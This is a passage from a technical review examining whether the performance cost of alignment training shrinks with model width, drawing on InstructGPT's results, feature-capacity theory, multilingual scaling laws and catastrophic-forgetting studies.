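The cause of negative transfer probably varies from case to case. Where data is plentiful and researchers have tuned the training well, the remaining trade-off between tasks may well reflect the limits of what a network of that size can learn. But small networks also do badly for reasons that better weights or more careful training would fix, so a loss of skill in a small model is only weak evidence that it had no spare capacity.

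### Where alignment training fits

Multitask results don't transfer directly to alignment training, because alignment training usually comes after pretraining. In multitask learning, every task's gradient contributes to each update, whereas ordinary fine-tuning includes no gradient from the old task. If the network in the example trained on A alone, each step of size 0.01 would raise B's loss by about 0.06 instead of 0.01, and no later gradient from B would correct the increase. Such a network could lose its ability to do B even with capacity for both tasks, as happened in Marek and colleagues' experiment without replay. The findings about capacity carry over only when something keeps the old objective present during the new training.

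Ouyang and colleagues did this at OpenAI in the models they called InstructGPT. In the reinforcement learning stage, they maximized the average of

reward − β × log(new model's probability / starting model's probability) + γ × log(probability of pretraining text)

The middle term is the KL penalty, with β set to 0.02. The last term trains the model on pretraining data again, with γ set to 27.8. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote and added the two sets of gradients together. The objective is a weighted sum of losses, as in multitask learning, with pretraining as the second task.

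The KL penalty is a poorer substitute for the old objective. It applies only to answers to customers' prompts and supplies no gradient from the pretraining data. In tests on the 1.3B model without the pretraining mix, raising β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, did not restore the lost reading-comprehension scores.

InstructGPT came in three sizes, so the published scores also show how the tax varied with size. The table gives the tax in few-shot tests as the untuned GPT-3 model's score minus InstructGPT's, in points on each test's own scale.

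| Test | Pretraining mix | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | No | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | Yes | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| DROP (reading) | No | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| DROP (reading) | Yes | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | No | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | Yes | −0.9 | −1.7 | −2.9 |
| French to English | No | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |
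| French to English | Yes | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

Without the mix, the largest model has the highest alignment tax on all four tests, the reverse of what Bai and colleagues found. These are the tests on which OpenAI reported losses, so they are not a neutral sample. On two others, for sentiment and for inference between sentences, the 175B model lost nothing or gained. The researchers also tuned the training less thoroughly at 175B, where they tried only two learning rates. Even so, the result fits poorly with the spare-capacity hypothesis, because the 175B model should have had the most spare capacity.

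With the mix, most of the tax disappears at every size. The 1.3B model stays within about half a point of its old score on SQuADv2, and OpenAI's labelers still preferred its answers to those of the untuned 175B model. So the small model had enough room to follow instructions without giving up reading comprehension.

Adding the pretraining mix did lower the small model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. At 1.3B, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell by 24, 22 and 55 points across three prompt formats. At 175B, it fell by 6 and 27 points in two of the formats and rose by 11 in the other. Two explanations fit this pattern, and the published scores can't separate them. The two objectives may compete for limited capacity, so that the small model loses more of the new one to keep the old, or the same γ may simply outweigh the reward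 more heavily in a small model.

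## Why a wider network may suffer less interference

InstructGPT's pretraining mix shows that a small model can keep its old skills if training still rewards them, but it doesn't explain why size should matter. Two theoretical papers propose explanations based on width. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats width as a limited number of places for features and works out which features get one. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) treats features as directions and calculates how much a safety feature overlaps with the features behind other skills. Neither paper measures an alignment tax in a trained model, so applying their results to one takes some care.

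### Which features get a place

Huang and colleagues start with a simplified network that learns a mixture of tasks at once. A task's frequency is its share of the training examples, and each task depends on a set of features. A feature's strength is how much the error on its task falls when the network represents it. All the tasks share a layer of width N, which turns an input into N numbers, and each task uses its own weights to compute its answer from those numbers. The features are at right angles to each other and there is no superposition, so the layer has room for exactly N of them.

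If the network leaves a feature out, the error on that task rises by the feature's strength, and the task counts toward the total error in proportion to its frequency. Each missing feature therefore costs the network

utility = frequency × strength

and the total error is the sum of the utilities of all the missing features. It follows that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. For example, a feature of strength 1 in a task that makes up 2 percent of the data has a utility of 0.02. A feature of strength 0.1 in a task that makes up half the data has a utility of 0.05, so it gets a place first.

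Each feature therefore has a critical width, the smallest width at which the network keeps it:

critical width = 1 + number of features with higher utility

A narrower network may still briefly learn a rare task's feature. Huang and colleagues analyze a single neuron that points almost exactly at a common task's feature. An example of the rare task tilts the neuron slightly toward that task's feature. Each later update on the common task multiplies the tilt by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01, only 13 percent of the tilt is left after 100 common-task updates, so the neuron has to learn the rare task's feature almost from scratch when that task next appears.

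Width helps in two ways. A wide network can give the rare feature a direction of its own, and the common tasks also disturb it less. The gradient of the common tasks can be no larger than

2 × √(highest utility among them × error that remains on them)

and a wide network has little error left on the common tasks because it has already learned most of their features.

Huang and colleagues trained networks of this kind to see whether gradient descent finds the best set of features. In the simplest case they used 32 tasks with one feature each, so the tenth most frequent task should need a width of 10. They tried widths from 1 to 64, and the results matched the prediction about as closely as the gaps between those widths allowed. In a version with several features per task, training ten times as long did not lower the error further, so the narrow networks' error was not just due to too little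 training.

### An illustration with an alignment feature

To apply the ranking to alignment, take an invented example in which the pretraining data contains five features, with utilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. Alignment training then adds a sixth feature with a utility of 0.50. Assume that the old data still counts in the loss at its old weight.

| Width | Kept before | Kept after | Pretrained utility lost |
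|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | All five | 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 6 | All five | All six | 0 |

The network of width 3 loses a fairly useful feature, the network of width 5 loses a marginal one, and the network of width 6 loses nothing. This is displacement, as premise 3 requires. This explanation also improves on the original hypothesis in one respect, because the performance loss shrinks with width even among networks that are full, so a large model could have almost no alignment tax without any spare capacity.

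The outcome depends on the alignment feature's utility. If that utility were 0.03 instead of 0.50, networks of width 3 and 4 would keep all their old features and fail to learn the new one. So when old data still counts in training, a small model may fall short on alignment instead of losing skills, as the 1.3B InstructGPT perhaps did on TruthfulQA.

The drop in a test score can also differ from the lost utility, because a benchmark tests a skill directly, however rare that skill is in the training data. Suppose the feature with utility 0.10 has a strength of 0.2 in a task that makes up half the data, and the feature with utility 0.02 has a strength of 1 in a task that makes up 2 percent of the data. Then the network of width 3 loses 0.2 on a test of the common task, and the network of width 5 loses 1 on a test of the rare one. The narrower network can't have a tax on the rare task, because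 it never learned that task. Whether the measured tax falls with width therefore depends partly on which tests the researchers choose.

### The same competition in language models

Huang and colleagues also looked for this competition in real pretraining. They trained OLMo language models of about 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of text, and mixed in artificial tasks that ordinary text would not contain. For these tasks, they gave 100 randomly chosen tokens hidden values from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a token that shows whether the first value is smaller than the second. In the addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two values, modulo 100. Each task has 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half for testing, so a model that only memorized its training examples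 would fail.

The tasks' frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch of training text to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and also got the unseen examples right. Apart from the smallest, all the models have 16 layers and differ mainly in width, which ranges from 192 at 20M to 4,096 at 4B, so the experiment is a better test of width than most comparisons of model size.

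To test whether models forget the task between examples, the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but bunched them together, up to 100 examples every 100 batches. The larger the gap between bunches, the worse the models learned the comparison task. With gaps of 100 batches, larger models retained more of what they had learned from each bunch.

During this training, the researchers computed the gradient of the comparison task over all 10,000 examples, which gives the direction that would improve the task most. They then measured the cosine between that direction and the gradient from the rest of the text. The cosine was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1B model, so the two gradients were almost at right angles in the 1B model.

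This is good evidence that ordinary text disturbs the task's parameters less in a wider network, but it doesn't show that the disturbance was harmful. The average cosine at 20M is positive, so to a first approximation, an average step on ordinary text would have helped the small model with the comparison task. Huang and colleagues attribute the overlap to random collisions, but random directions should have an average cosine of about zero. The results on forgetting between bunches are better evidence of harm, because they measure performance on the task itself.

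The gradient figures are also limited to the comparison task and to the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients. The experiment does show that width can reduce interference between tasks that a language model learns together in pretraining, but it did not include any alignment training.

### When the old data no longer counts

The ranking by utility assumes that old and new data both contribute to the loss. In plain fine-tuning, the old tasks have a frequency of zero, so their features have a utility of zero. In the illustration, a network of width 6 that learns the new feature would then have the same loss whether it kept all five old features or none of them. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the network to keep them. It can lose old features even when it has enough capacity for them, and whether it does depends on the path that gradient descent takes.

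Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, proved this for linear regression. Their model learns one task perfectly and then learns another without seeing the first again. The second task has the same answers, but its inputs are rotated at random in a share α of the dimensions. The proof gives the expected error on the first task afterwards, for the least favorable data. On a scale where 1 is the error of a model that always predicts zero, the result is

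2α when the model has only as many parameters as the data has dimensions
α² × (1 − α)² when it has vastly more

If the rotation affects half the dimensions, extra parameters reduce the error from 1 to 0.0625, but not to zero, even though the larger model has parameter settings that solve both tasks perfectly. The formula predicts no forgetting in very large models when the tasks are identical (α = 0) or when the rotation affects every dimension (α = 1). Forgetting is worst when the tasks are moderately similar, which may well be true of alignment training and the training before it, since alignment training uses ordinary language for a new purpose.

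Marek and colleagues found the same kind of avoidable loss in language models as in their four-task experiment. They pretrained a 205M-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned it on mathematics, which made it worse at predicting web text. Penalizing changes in its predictions on old text nearly eliminated the damage, and applying the penalty to text the model had generated itself worked just as well.

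A wider network may also forget less because its internal features change less during training, a reason unrelated to spare capacity. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers of different widths on one set of categories after another. In one standard setup, features change less the wider the network is, which researchers call lazy training, and wider networks forgot less. In another setup, which adjusts the network's output and learning rate so that features change by the same amount at every width, extra width did not reduce forgetting.

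Wide networks had the same number of neurons in both setups, so the number of neurons cannot explain the difference between the setups. This is a serious problem for premise 4, which says that spare capacity is enough to protect old skills. If alignment training is lazy in large models, the tax could shrink with size because the features hardly move, whether or not any of them were free. But the result may not carry over to language models, because the classifiers learned from scratch and language models are already pretrained when alignment training begins.

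InstructGPT with the pretraining mix comes closest to a real test of the ranking, because the old data still counted during its training. All else being equal, the ranking suggests that larger models should lose less. But with the mix, the tax was already small at 1.3B, and on three of the four tests it did not fall steadily with size. The theory could still hold if alignment displaced only features of very low utility even in the smallest model, but then width would hardly matter to those tests at the sizes OpenAI trained.

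### The alignment tax as an angle

Young's account, which doesn't require features to exclude one another, starts from the internal state of a network at one layer. This state is a vector of d numbers, where d is the width, and alignment training shifts it. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a single direction, and that the output becomes safer the further the state moves along it. Each skill also has a direction, the one in which its score rises fastest. All the combinations of the skill directions make up the capability subspace.

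Young then defines a tax rate:

τ = squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability subspace

The safety direction has a length of 1, so τ lies between 0 and 1. With only one skill, τ is the squared cosine of the angle between the safety direction and the skill's direction. An angle of 90 degrees gives a τ of 0, and 60 degrees gives 0.25. τ is a rate rather than a difference between test scores, and the score a model loses also depends on how far training moves the model.

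The rate determines how much safety a model could gain for free. If training can shift the state by a distance of at most B, the largest gain in safety that leaves every skill untouched is

B × √(1 − τ)

At a rate of 0.25, for example, this is still 87 percent of the gain that would be possible if skills did not matter.

### Overlap that shrinks and overlap that stays

Young predicts how τ changes with width by distinguishing intrinsic from incidental overlap. Intrinsic overlap comes from the tasks themselves and would remain in a network of unlimited width. Young's example is persuasive writing, which, like manipulation, requires a model of the reader's beliefs and emotions. Safety training meant to suppress manipulation may therefore affect persuasion however large the network is.

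Incidental overlap is a product of superposition. A feature for refusing dangerous requests may have nothing to do with French grammar and still point slightly in the same direction. To estimate the size of this effect, Young treats unrelated skills as random directions. Each then has an average squared overlap of 1/d with the safety direction, the same figure as for features in superposition. With m′ unrelated skills, the total comes to about m′/d, and so

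τ ≈ τ0 + m′/d

where τ0 is the intrinsic part.

If a model has 100 unrelated skills and an intrinsic part of 0.05 (again, illustrative numbers), the rate is 0.05 + 100/512 ≈ 0.245 at a width of 512 and 0.05 + 100/8,192 ≈ 0.062 at a width of 8,192. The formula is only approximate here, because Young's full theorem requires the skill directions to be almost perpendicular. With 100 skills, their overlaps would have to stay below 0.01, while random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04. But a random subspace of 100 dimensions captures 100/512 of a fixed direction's squared length on average, so the example should be roughly right.

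The practical effect is smaller than the fourfold drop in the rate suggests. The safety gain possible without losing capability rises only from 87 to 97 percent of the maximum, so even the narrow model would get most of the available safety without that loss if training could avoid the skill directions. Ordinary training is not constrained to avoid them. If it moves the state straight along the safety direction, the part of the movement within the capability subspace is √τ times the whole, which is about 0.50 at a width of 512 and 0.25 at 8,192. Making the network 16 times as wide would therefore only halve the disturbance.

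The rate stops falling if m′ grows in proportion to d. Suppose the model of width 8,192 had 1,600 unrelated skills instead of 100. Then m′/d would be 1,600/8,192, the same as 100/512, and the rate would still be 0.245. This is realistic because larger models acquire more skills. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, the number of features a network keeps equals its width as long as there are more left to learn. If a constant share of those features served skills unrelated to safety, m′ would grow in proportion to d.

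Researchers usually compare models of different sizes on the same benchmarks rather than on everything the models can do, which helps the spare-capacity hypothesis. The expected squared overlap between safety and any one unrelated skill is 1/d, no matter how many other skills the model has. So the tax rate on a fixed set of tests should fall with width even if the rate across all the model's skills stays the same. A falling tax on seven benchmarks would then show that alignment interferes less with each of those skills in a larger model, but it wouldn't show that alignment disturbs less of what the model can do overall.

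### Disturbance is not always loss

A squared projection discards the sign of the overlap, so it cannot distinguish conflict from synergy. Suppose the safety direction is at 60 degrees to one skill and 120 degrees to another. The cosines are 0.5 and −0.5, which both square to a rate of 0.25, but a shift along the safety direction improves the first skill and damages the second.

Young describes a rate of 1 as the case in which any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. That is true if the two directions are opposite. If they are the same, Young's own formula for the best possible trade-off reduces to

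change in safety = change in capability

so both improve together, which is the most favorable case there could be. The paper does have a separate result on "negative tax", where improving a capability also adds to safety, but the rate itself can't show which case applies. It measures how strongly alignment training affects other skills, not whether it harms them.

Incidental overlaps as Young describes them are random, so they should be positive about as often as negative. Small models would then show larger changes than big ones, but in both directions, and the changes would tend to cancel out across benchmarks. Incidental overlap therefore doesn't predict the alignment tax that Bai and colleagues found, in which small models lost accuracy on average.

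One plausible repair to the argument is to assume that pretraining has already brought a skill close to its best possible state. A shift in either direction would then make the skill worse, and the damage would grow with the square of the shift, so a squared projection would be a sensible measure of it. But Young defines a skill's direction as the one in which its score rises fastest, and no such direction exists at an exact optimum, so the repair needs a different definition. It also does not explain why the larger models improved on zero-shot tests. Those gains would have to come from positive intrinsic overlap or from something outside the theory.

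Young's assumptions also limit how far the formula can be trusted. It applies to small shifts, and larger ones could change the safety and skill directions. Experiments on refusal give some support for treating safety as one direction, but training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless may involve many more. The directions for unrelated skills are also unlikely to be truly random, since training arranges features in structured ways. Young acknowledges this and considers the predicted rate of decline less secure than the distinction between a part that shrinks and a part that stays.

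The paper presents no new experiment. It shows that five earlier findings fit the geometry, but Young concedes that they would fit any theory in which the trade-off varies smoothly between none and total. Young proposes to test the theory by plotting the tax on each benchmark against width. OpenAI's published scores allow a rough version of this test. Without the pretraining mix, the tax was higher at 175B than at 1.3B on all four benchmarks, whereas the theory allows only a decline or a plateau on a fixed set of benchmarks. The theory could still be right if training moved the 175B model further from its starting point, but then width would not determine the size of the tax.

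## The curse of multilinguality as a precedent

Training one network on many languages involves a trade-off that resembles the alignment tax. In a network of fixed size, adding languages eventually lowers performance in all of them, and a larger network loses less. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. It is a useful comparison because they have varied network size, data and the number of tasks far more systematically for languages than anyone has for alignment training.

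### Adding languages to a network of fixed size

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues named the curse in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). They trained networks of the same size to fill in missing words in text from 7, 15, 30, 60 or 100 languages. They tested the networks mainly on XNLI, a multilingual test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 raised scores, especially in the low-resource languages, Swahili and Urdu, which had little text to learn from. Beyond 15, scores fell in every language. Overall accuracy was 71.8 percent with 7 languages and 67.7 percent with 100.

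Widening the network from 768 to 960 let it handle 30 languages as well as the original handled 7. A network with 100 languages still lagged behind at a width of 1,152. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary, because 100 languages had to share the same 150,000 tokens that the other networks used for fewer languages. In another test with 100 languages, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the network to keep the total number of parameters the same. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percent, so part of the problem was how the parameters were divided between the vocabulary and the rest of the network.

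Some of the decline may also have a cause other than limited capacity, since every added language takes a share of the training steps away from the others. The researchers also found that better and longer training alone raised an earlier multilingual model from 71.3 to more than 75 percent, a gain about as large as the loss from adding the extra 93 languages. A network that can still gain that much from more training has probably not reached the limit of what its parameters can hold.

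Chang, Arnett and colleagues removed two of these complications in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023). They trained more than 10,000 small models, each with one target language, covering 252 languages in all. The target language had its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so other languages could not take up space in its vocabulary. They also kept the amount of target-language text the same when they added text in ten other languages.

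They expressed each result as the amount of target-language text that a single-language model of the same size would need to do equally well. In the largest of their three designs, which has about 30 million parameters in its single-language version, they added a billion tokens from similar languages. For a target language with only 1 million tokens, this helped as much as adding 22 percent more text in that language. For a target with 1 billion tokens, it hurt as much as removing 63 percent of the text, so the model performed like a single-language model trained on 370 million tokens. Across all their settings, the gains reached 33 percent and the losses exceeded 85 percent. The gains depended mainly on how similar the languages were in syntax, and shared vocabulary added little.

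This is better evidence of competition for shared parameters, because the target language kept all its text and tokens. Chang and colleagues think limited capacity is the likely cause. The storage figures make this plausible, since 30 million parameters hold about 108 million bits at 3.6 bits each, and a billion tokens contain roughly a billion bits. But the multilingual models had at most 45 million parameters, so the study can't show whether the harm disappears in larger ones.

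### Translation networks that outgrow interference

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, found that interference between languages disappears in larger translation models. They trained networks with 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters, all with the same number of layers, so the sizes differ mainly in width. They compared the loss of each multilingual network with that of a network of the same size trained on only one language pair. In one comparison, 15.2 million English-Spanish sentence pairs made up a fifth of the multilingual training data. Adding the other languages made the English-Spanish loss much worse at 11M and 44M parameters but did no harm at 176M. At 704M, the multilingual network was clearly better than the one trained only on English-Spanish.

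How large a network has to be depends on how much data it has for the target language. When the researchers varied the amount of data in other languages, the effect of that data changed from benefit to harm at the same point for the 176M-parameter network with 15.2 million Spanish pairs and the 44M-parameter network with 3.8 million. Both networks have about 11.6 parameters per Spanish pair.

Splitting the same amount of non-Spanish data among 1, 4 or 14 languages gave similar results, though more languages helped slightly when Spanish had little data. The other languages' similarity to Spanish made little difference when all the Spanish data was used. With only 118,000 Spanish pairs, French helped more than Chinese did, which agrees with what Chang and colleagues found for low-resource languages.

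Shaham and colleagues also traced some interference to a training setting. Developers usually choose how often to sample each language with a temperature T:

share of a language ∝ (its share of the data)^(1/T)

Czech had 51.8 million sentence pairs in this study and Gujarati had 0.156 million, so at a sampling temperature of T = 1 the network trains on 332 Czech examples for every Gujarati one. At T = 5, the ratio falls to 332^(1/5), or about 3.2. Earlier work mostly used T = 5, but in the two larger networks T = 1 or 2 was often better for both high-resource and low-resource languages. Some earlier reports of severe interference may therefore reflect a badly chosen temperature.

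The effect of size may not be due to spare capacity. Every network trained for at most 100,000 steps, so a network that used a fifth of them for Spanish trained on fewer Spanish examples than its Spanish-only counterpart. If larger networks learn more from each example, they could make up for this even if the smaller ones also had spare capacity.

### The ATLAS law

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, turned the trade-off into a formula. They trained networks with 10 million to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of up to 50 languages, sampled equally, and fitted

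L(N, D, K) = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

The symbols mean the following:

- L is the network's loss on one of its languages, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.
- N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens in that one language, and K the number of languages.
- A and B are constants that set the size of the two terms.
- α and β describe how quickly the terms shrink as N and D grow.
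- φ and ψ describe how the terms change as K grows.

The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Doubling the number of languages therefore raises the part of the loss that comes from limited model size by about 8 percent (2^0.11 ≈ 1.08) and lowers the part that comes from limited data by about 3 percent (2^(−0.04) ≈ 0.97). The decrease reflects positive transfer, in which text in one language partly substitutes for text in another.

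To see how much larger a network must be for twice as many languages, hold the first term constant. This requires (2K)^φ / N′^α = K^φ / N^α, where N′ is the new size, so

N′ / N = 2^(φ/α)

Longpre and colleagues calculate that four times as many languages require 1.4 times as many parameters, which implies that φ/α is about 0.24. Doubling the number of languages therefore requires 2^0.24, or about 1.18, times as many parameters. Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) give the same factor in *ATLAS*, a blog post on the same work, along with 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then has 17 percent less text than before, which transfer between languages makes up for.

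Training a second network for the new languages instead would double both the parameters and the computation. The shared network needs almost as much computation (1.18 × 1.66 ≈ 1.96 times the original) but about 40 percent fewer parameters than the two separate networks. If every language needed its own parameters, the shared network would need as many as the two separate networks combined.

The first term can also be written as A / (N / K^0.24)^α, so it has the same value for a network with K languages as for a single-language network with N / K^0.24 parameters. Adding a second language has the same effect on this term as removing 15 percent of the parameters, and using 50 languages has the same effect as making the network 2.6 times smaller.

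The formula also shows how a loss can turn into a gain. Subtracting the loss of a single-language network with the same N and D gives

extra loss from the other languages = A·(K^φ − 1) / N^α − B·(1 − K^ψ) / D^β

The first part is the loss from sharing capacity, which shrinks as the network grows. The second is the benefit of transfer, which doesn't depend on the network's size. Training on other languages can therefore hurt a small network but help a large one, as happened with Spanish. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in zero-shot tests after RLHF, including gains in large models that spare capacity alone can't explain.

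The formula fits the losses well (R² is at least 0.87), but its capacity term falls smoothly with N because Longpre and colleagues chose a power law. The fit is therefore no evidence against a threshold at which a network becomes full. A positive φ also doesn't show that the network ran out of parameters, because anything that makes several languages harder to learn together in a small network, including trouble in optimization, would make φ positive.

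Tests on pairs of languages support the idea that increasing a network's size reduces interference. Some languages harm others in small networks, as English harms Chinese, but the harm is closer to zero in larger networks. When one language helps another, as Spanish helps Portuguese, the benefit grows modestly with size.

### Doubts about capacity as the cause

*There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proves that another language needs very little extra width in principle, which bears on whether the curse is a shortage of width. The proof concerns embeddings, the vectors that represent words or texts, and requires them to meet three conditions. First, concepts must have the same pattern of similarities within each language, so that "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in German as well as in English. Second, a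 word must be closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept. Third, no two vectors may be too close to tell apart.

The proof constructs vectors that meet all three requirements by appending a short language vector to each concept's vector. "Dog" and "Hund" then share a concept vector and differ only in the language vector. Every language can reuse the dimensions that hold the concepts, so only the language vectors need extra dimensions. The number of well-separated directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the extra dimensions needed for L languages grow only as log L. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions could be enough for 7,000 languages.

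This is a strong argument against one version of the capacity explanation, in which each language needs its own share of the width. But it assumes that all languages express the same concepts, and it concerns only how the vectors are arranged. A network also has to store which word goes with which concept, and the storage needed grows in proportion to the number of languages. As a rough illustration, matching 30,000 words to 30,000 concepts takes about 15 bits per word, or 450,000 bits per language. A hundred languages would take 45 million bits, or about 22 million parameters at 2 bits each. That is a tiny share of a network with billions of parameters, but a serious burden for the models of Chang and colleagues.

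Bafna and colleagues also trained small networks on up to 100 languages under eight sets of conditions, varying whether the total amount of text grew with the number of languages, whether each language got an equal share, and whether they tested all the languages or a fixed ten. In four of the eight, every measure got worse. In the other four, the tested languages generally kept plenty of text. In one of these, ten high-resource languages kept all their text while they added up to 90 others, and embedding quality stayed roughly stable. For embedding quality, having less text per language seems to matter more than having less network capacity per language.

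In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) tried to rule out the amount of data as the cause. The task is to rewrite informal spellings in standard form, such as "tmrw" as "tomorrow". Rahbar trained a network with 1.49 million parameters on random selections from twelve datasets, each for one language or a mixture of two. The score is the share of the possible improvement over the unchanged text that the network achieves. For ten of the datasets, it averaged 0.312 when the network learned one language, 0.316 with two and 0.191 with all twelve, a drop of 40 percent from the peak. On the Spanish and Italian datasets, the network made the text worse overall at every number of languages, and Rahbar left them out of the average. Including them gives a drop of 45 percent.

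Rahbar then kept the total amount of data constant as the number of languages grew, and the drop increased to 52 percent. Rahbar concludes from this that the amount of data does not explain the decline. The inference is doubtful, because with a fixed total each language gets less data as more are added, and less data per language would also make the decline steeper.

The original version, in which each language kept all its data, is more informative, but the amount of training per language varied. Training lasted at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, or about 2 million tokens, which allows 58 passes through the English data alone but only 7 through all twelve datasets together. Rahbar acknowledges that the design cannot separate a lack of parameters per language from less training per language or interference between the languages' representations, and uses "capacity" for all three. The spare-capacity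 hypothesis depends specifically on a lack of parameters.

Direct measurements inside multilingual models are rare. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, studied how 24 English, Spanish and multilingual models represent ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They tested how well the distance between a model's two vectors for a word predicted people's judgments of how related the two meanings are. After controlling for size, language and layer, they found that distances in multilingual models explained less of the variation in these judgments than distances in monolingual models, by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

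Three measurements together accounted for this penalty statistically: how evenly the vectors spread out in different directions, how much attention the model gave to the word that settles the meaning, and how many pieces the tokenizer split the ambiguous word into. Uneven spread, the measurement closest to crowding among features, barely improved the prediction on its own, while the number of pieces improved it much more. Attention also improved the prediction, but contrary to expectation, more attention to the clue went with worse performance. Trott and Rivière stress that these are correlations and that one factor may be behind all three.

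### From languages to alignment training

The two cases differ most in timing, since a network usually learns its languages together but alignment training comes after pretraining. Like other multitask results, the multilingual ones apply most directly when alignment training also includes pretraining data, as in InstructGPT.

Some evidence suggests that interference in joint training and damage in later training are related. Longpre and colleagues took a network that had already learned roughly 420 languages, trained it further on just one, and recorded how its performance on the others changed. They repeated this for many languages. From these changes and from how much each language gained from its own training, they could predict fairly well which pairs help or harm each other in joint training (R² = 0.85). The same pairs therefore tend to interfere in both settings, but this doesn't show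 that a larger network protects old skills equally well in both.

The last stage of training can also undo some earlier harm. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* reports that a 2021 search model pretrained on 29 languages did worse than one pretrained on 11, but the gap narrowed after further training on the test languages. Alignment training also comes last, but it harms earlier skills because it rewards something else.

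The amounts of data also differ greatly. In the translation experiments, the performance of small networks dropped more as the share of other data grew. Alignment data is a tiny fraction of the size of pretraining data, so in joint training it would resemble a very low-resource language and should do little harm. If the alignment tax in small models is large anyway, the more likely reason is that alignment training leaves out the pretraining data, and we can learn little about that effect from the curse of multilinguality.

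There is also much more to learn in a language than in a preference for helpful answers. The word list in the illustration takes 450,000 bits, more than four times the maximum in 100,000 preference labels, and it leaves out grammar and everything people have written in the language. Even so, according to the ATLAS law, a second language takes up only 15 percent of a model's parameters. If alignment took up as much, a model with 13 million parameters would perform like one with 11 million, which would be a small alignment tax. The small models of Bai and colleagues seem to have lost more performance than that, although their benchmark scores are not directly comparable with a language-modeling loss.

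Part of the multilingual penalty has no counterpart in alignment. New languages compete for tokens in a shared vocabulary, which Conneau et al. and Trott and Rivière both link to worse performance. Alignment training ordinarily keeps the model's existing tokenizer.

In another respect, alignment may be harder than multilingual training, because it often requires a different output from pretraining for the same input. For example, a pretrained model may give a plausible answer to a dangerous question, while alignment training trains it to refuse. Two languages rarely conflict in this way, since the text itself shows whether to continue in French or English. Extra capacity doesn't let a model meet both requirements unless something in the prompt indicates which one applies.

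The comparison is most useful for positive transfer. Related languages share concepts and grammar, so adding one to the training data can improve performance on another. In alignment, the similar benefit would be a better understanding of instructions, as Wei and colleagues suggested. The size of this benefit does not necessarily depend on the network's spare capacity, so researchers would have to estimate it separately from the loss caused by limited capacity.

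An ATLAS-style law for alignment could test the spare-capacity hypothesis. K would be the number of objectives, counting pretraining as the first. The law would support the hypothesis only if φ were positive across several sizes of one model family trained with the same recipe, and if the alignment tax rose as developers added objectives. Both results would also have to hold when the old data stays in training and each objective gets the same amount of training at every K. Otherwise φ would partly measure forgetting or undertraining. Objectives are awkward to count, because "helpful" and "harmless" are not separate units the way French and Chinese are. The translation results suggest using the amount of alignment data instead, since the amount of data mattered far more there than the number of languages.

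OpenAI published too few scores to fit such a law, but the scores do constrain its form. With the pretraining mix, the tax on translation from French was lower at 6B than at either 1.3B or 175B. When the data and recipe are fixed, the ATLAS formula can rise or fall with model size, but it cannot fall and then rise.

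## Does forgetting during fine-tuning shrink with model size?

Premise 4 of the spare-capacity hypothesis is that new training leaves old skills in place when a network has room for both. Researchers can test this without alignment data by training networks of several sizes on one task after another. The results conflict. Larger image models mostly forget less, but larger models in one language model family appeared to forget more, and size made no difference in another. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers measured forgetting and at what point they compared the models.

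### Pretrained image models

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, pretrained image classifiers on about 14 million pictures in some 26,000 categories. They fine-tuned each classifier first to tell apart airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and then to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. While learning the second task, a vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 percent in accuracy on the first task, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent.

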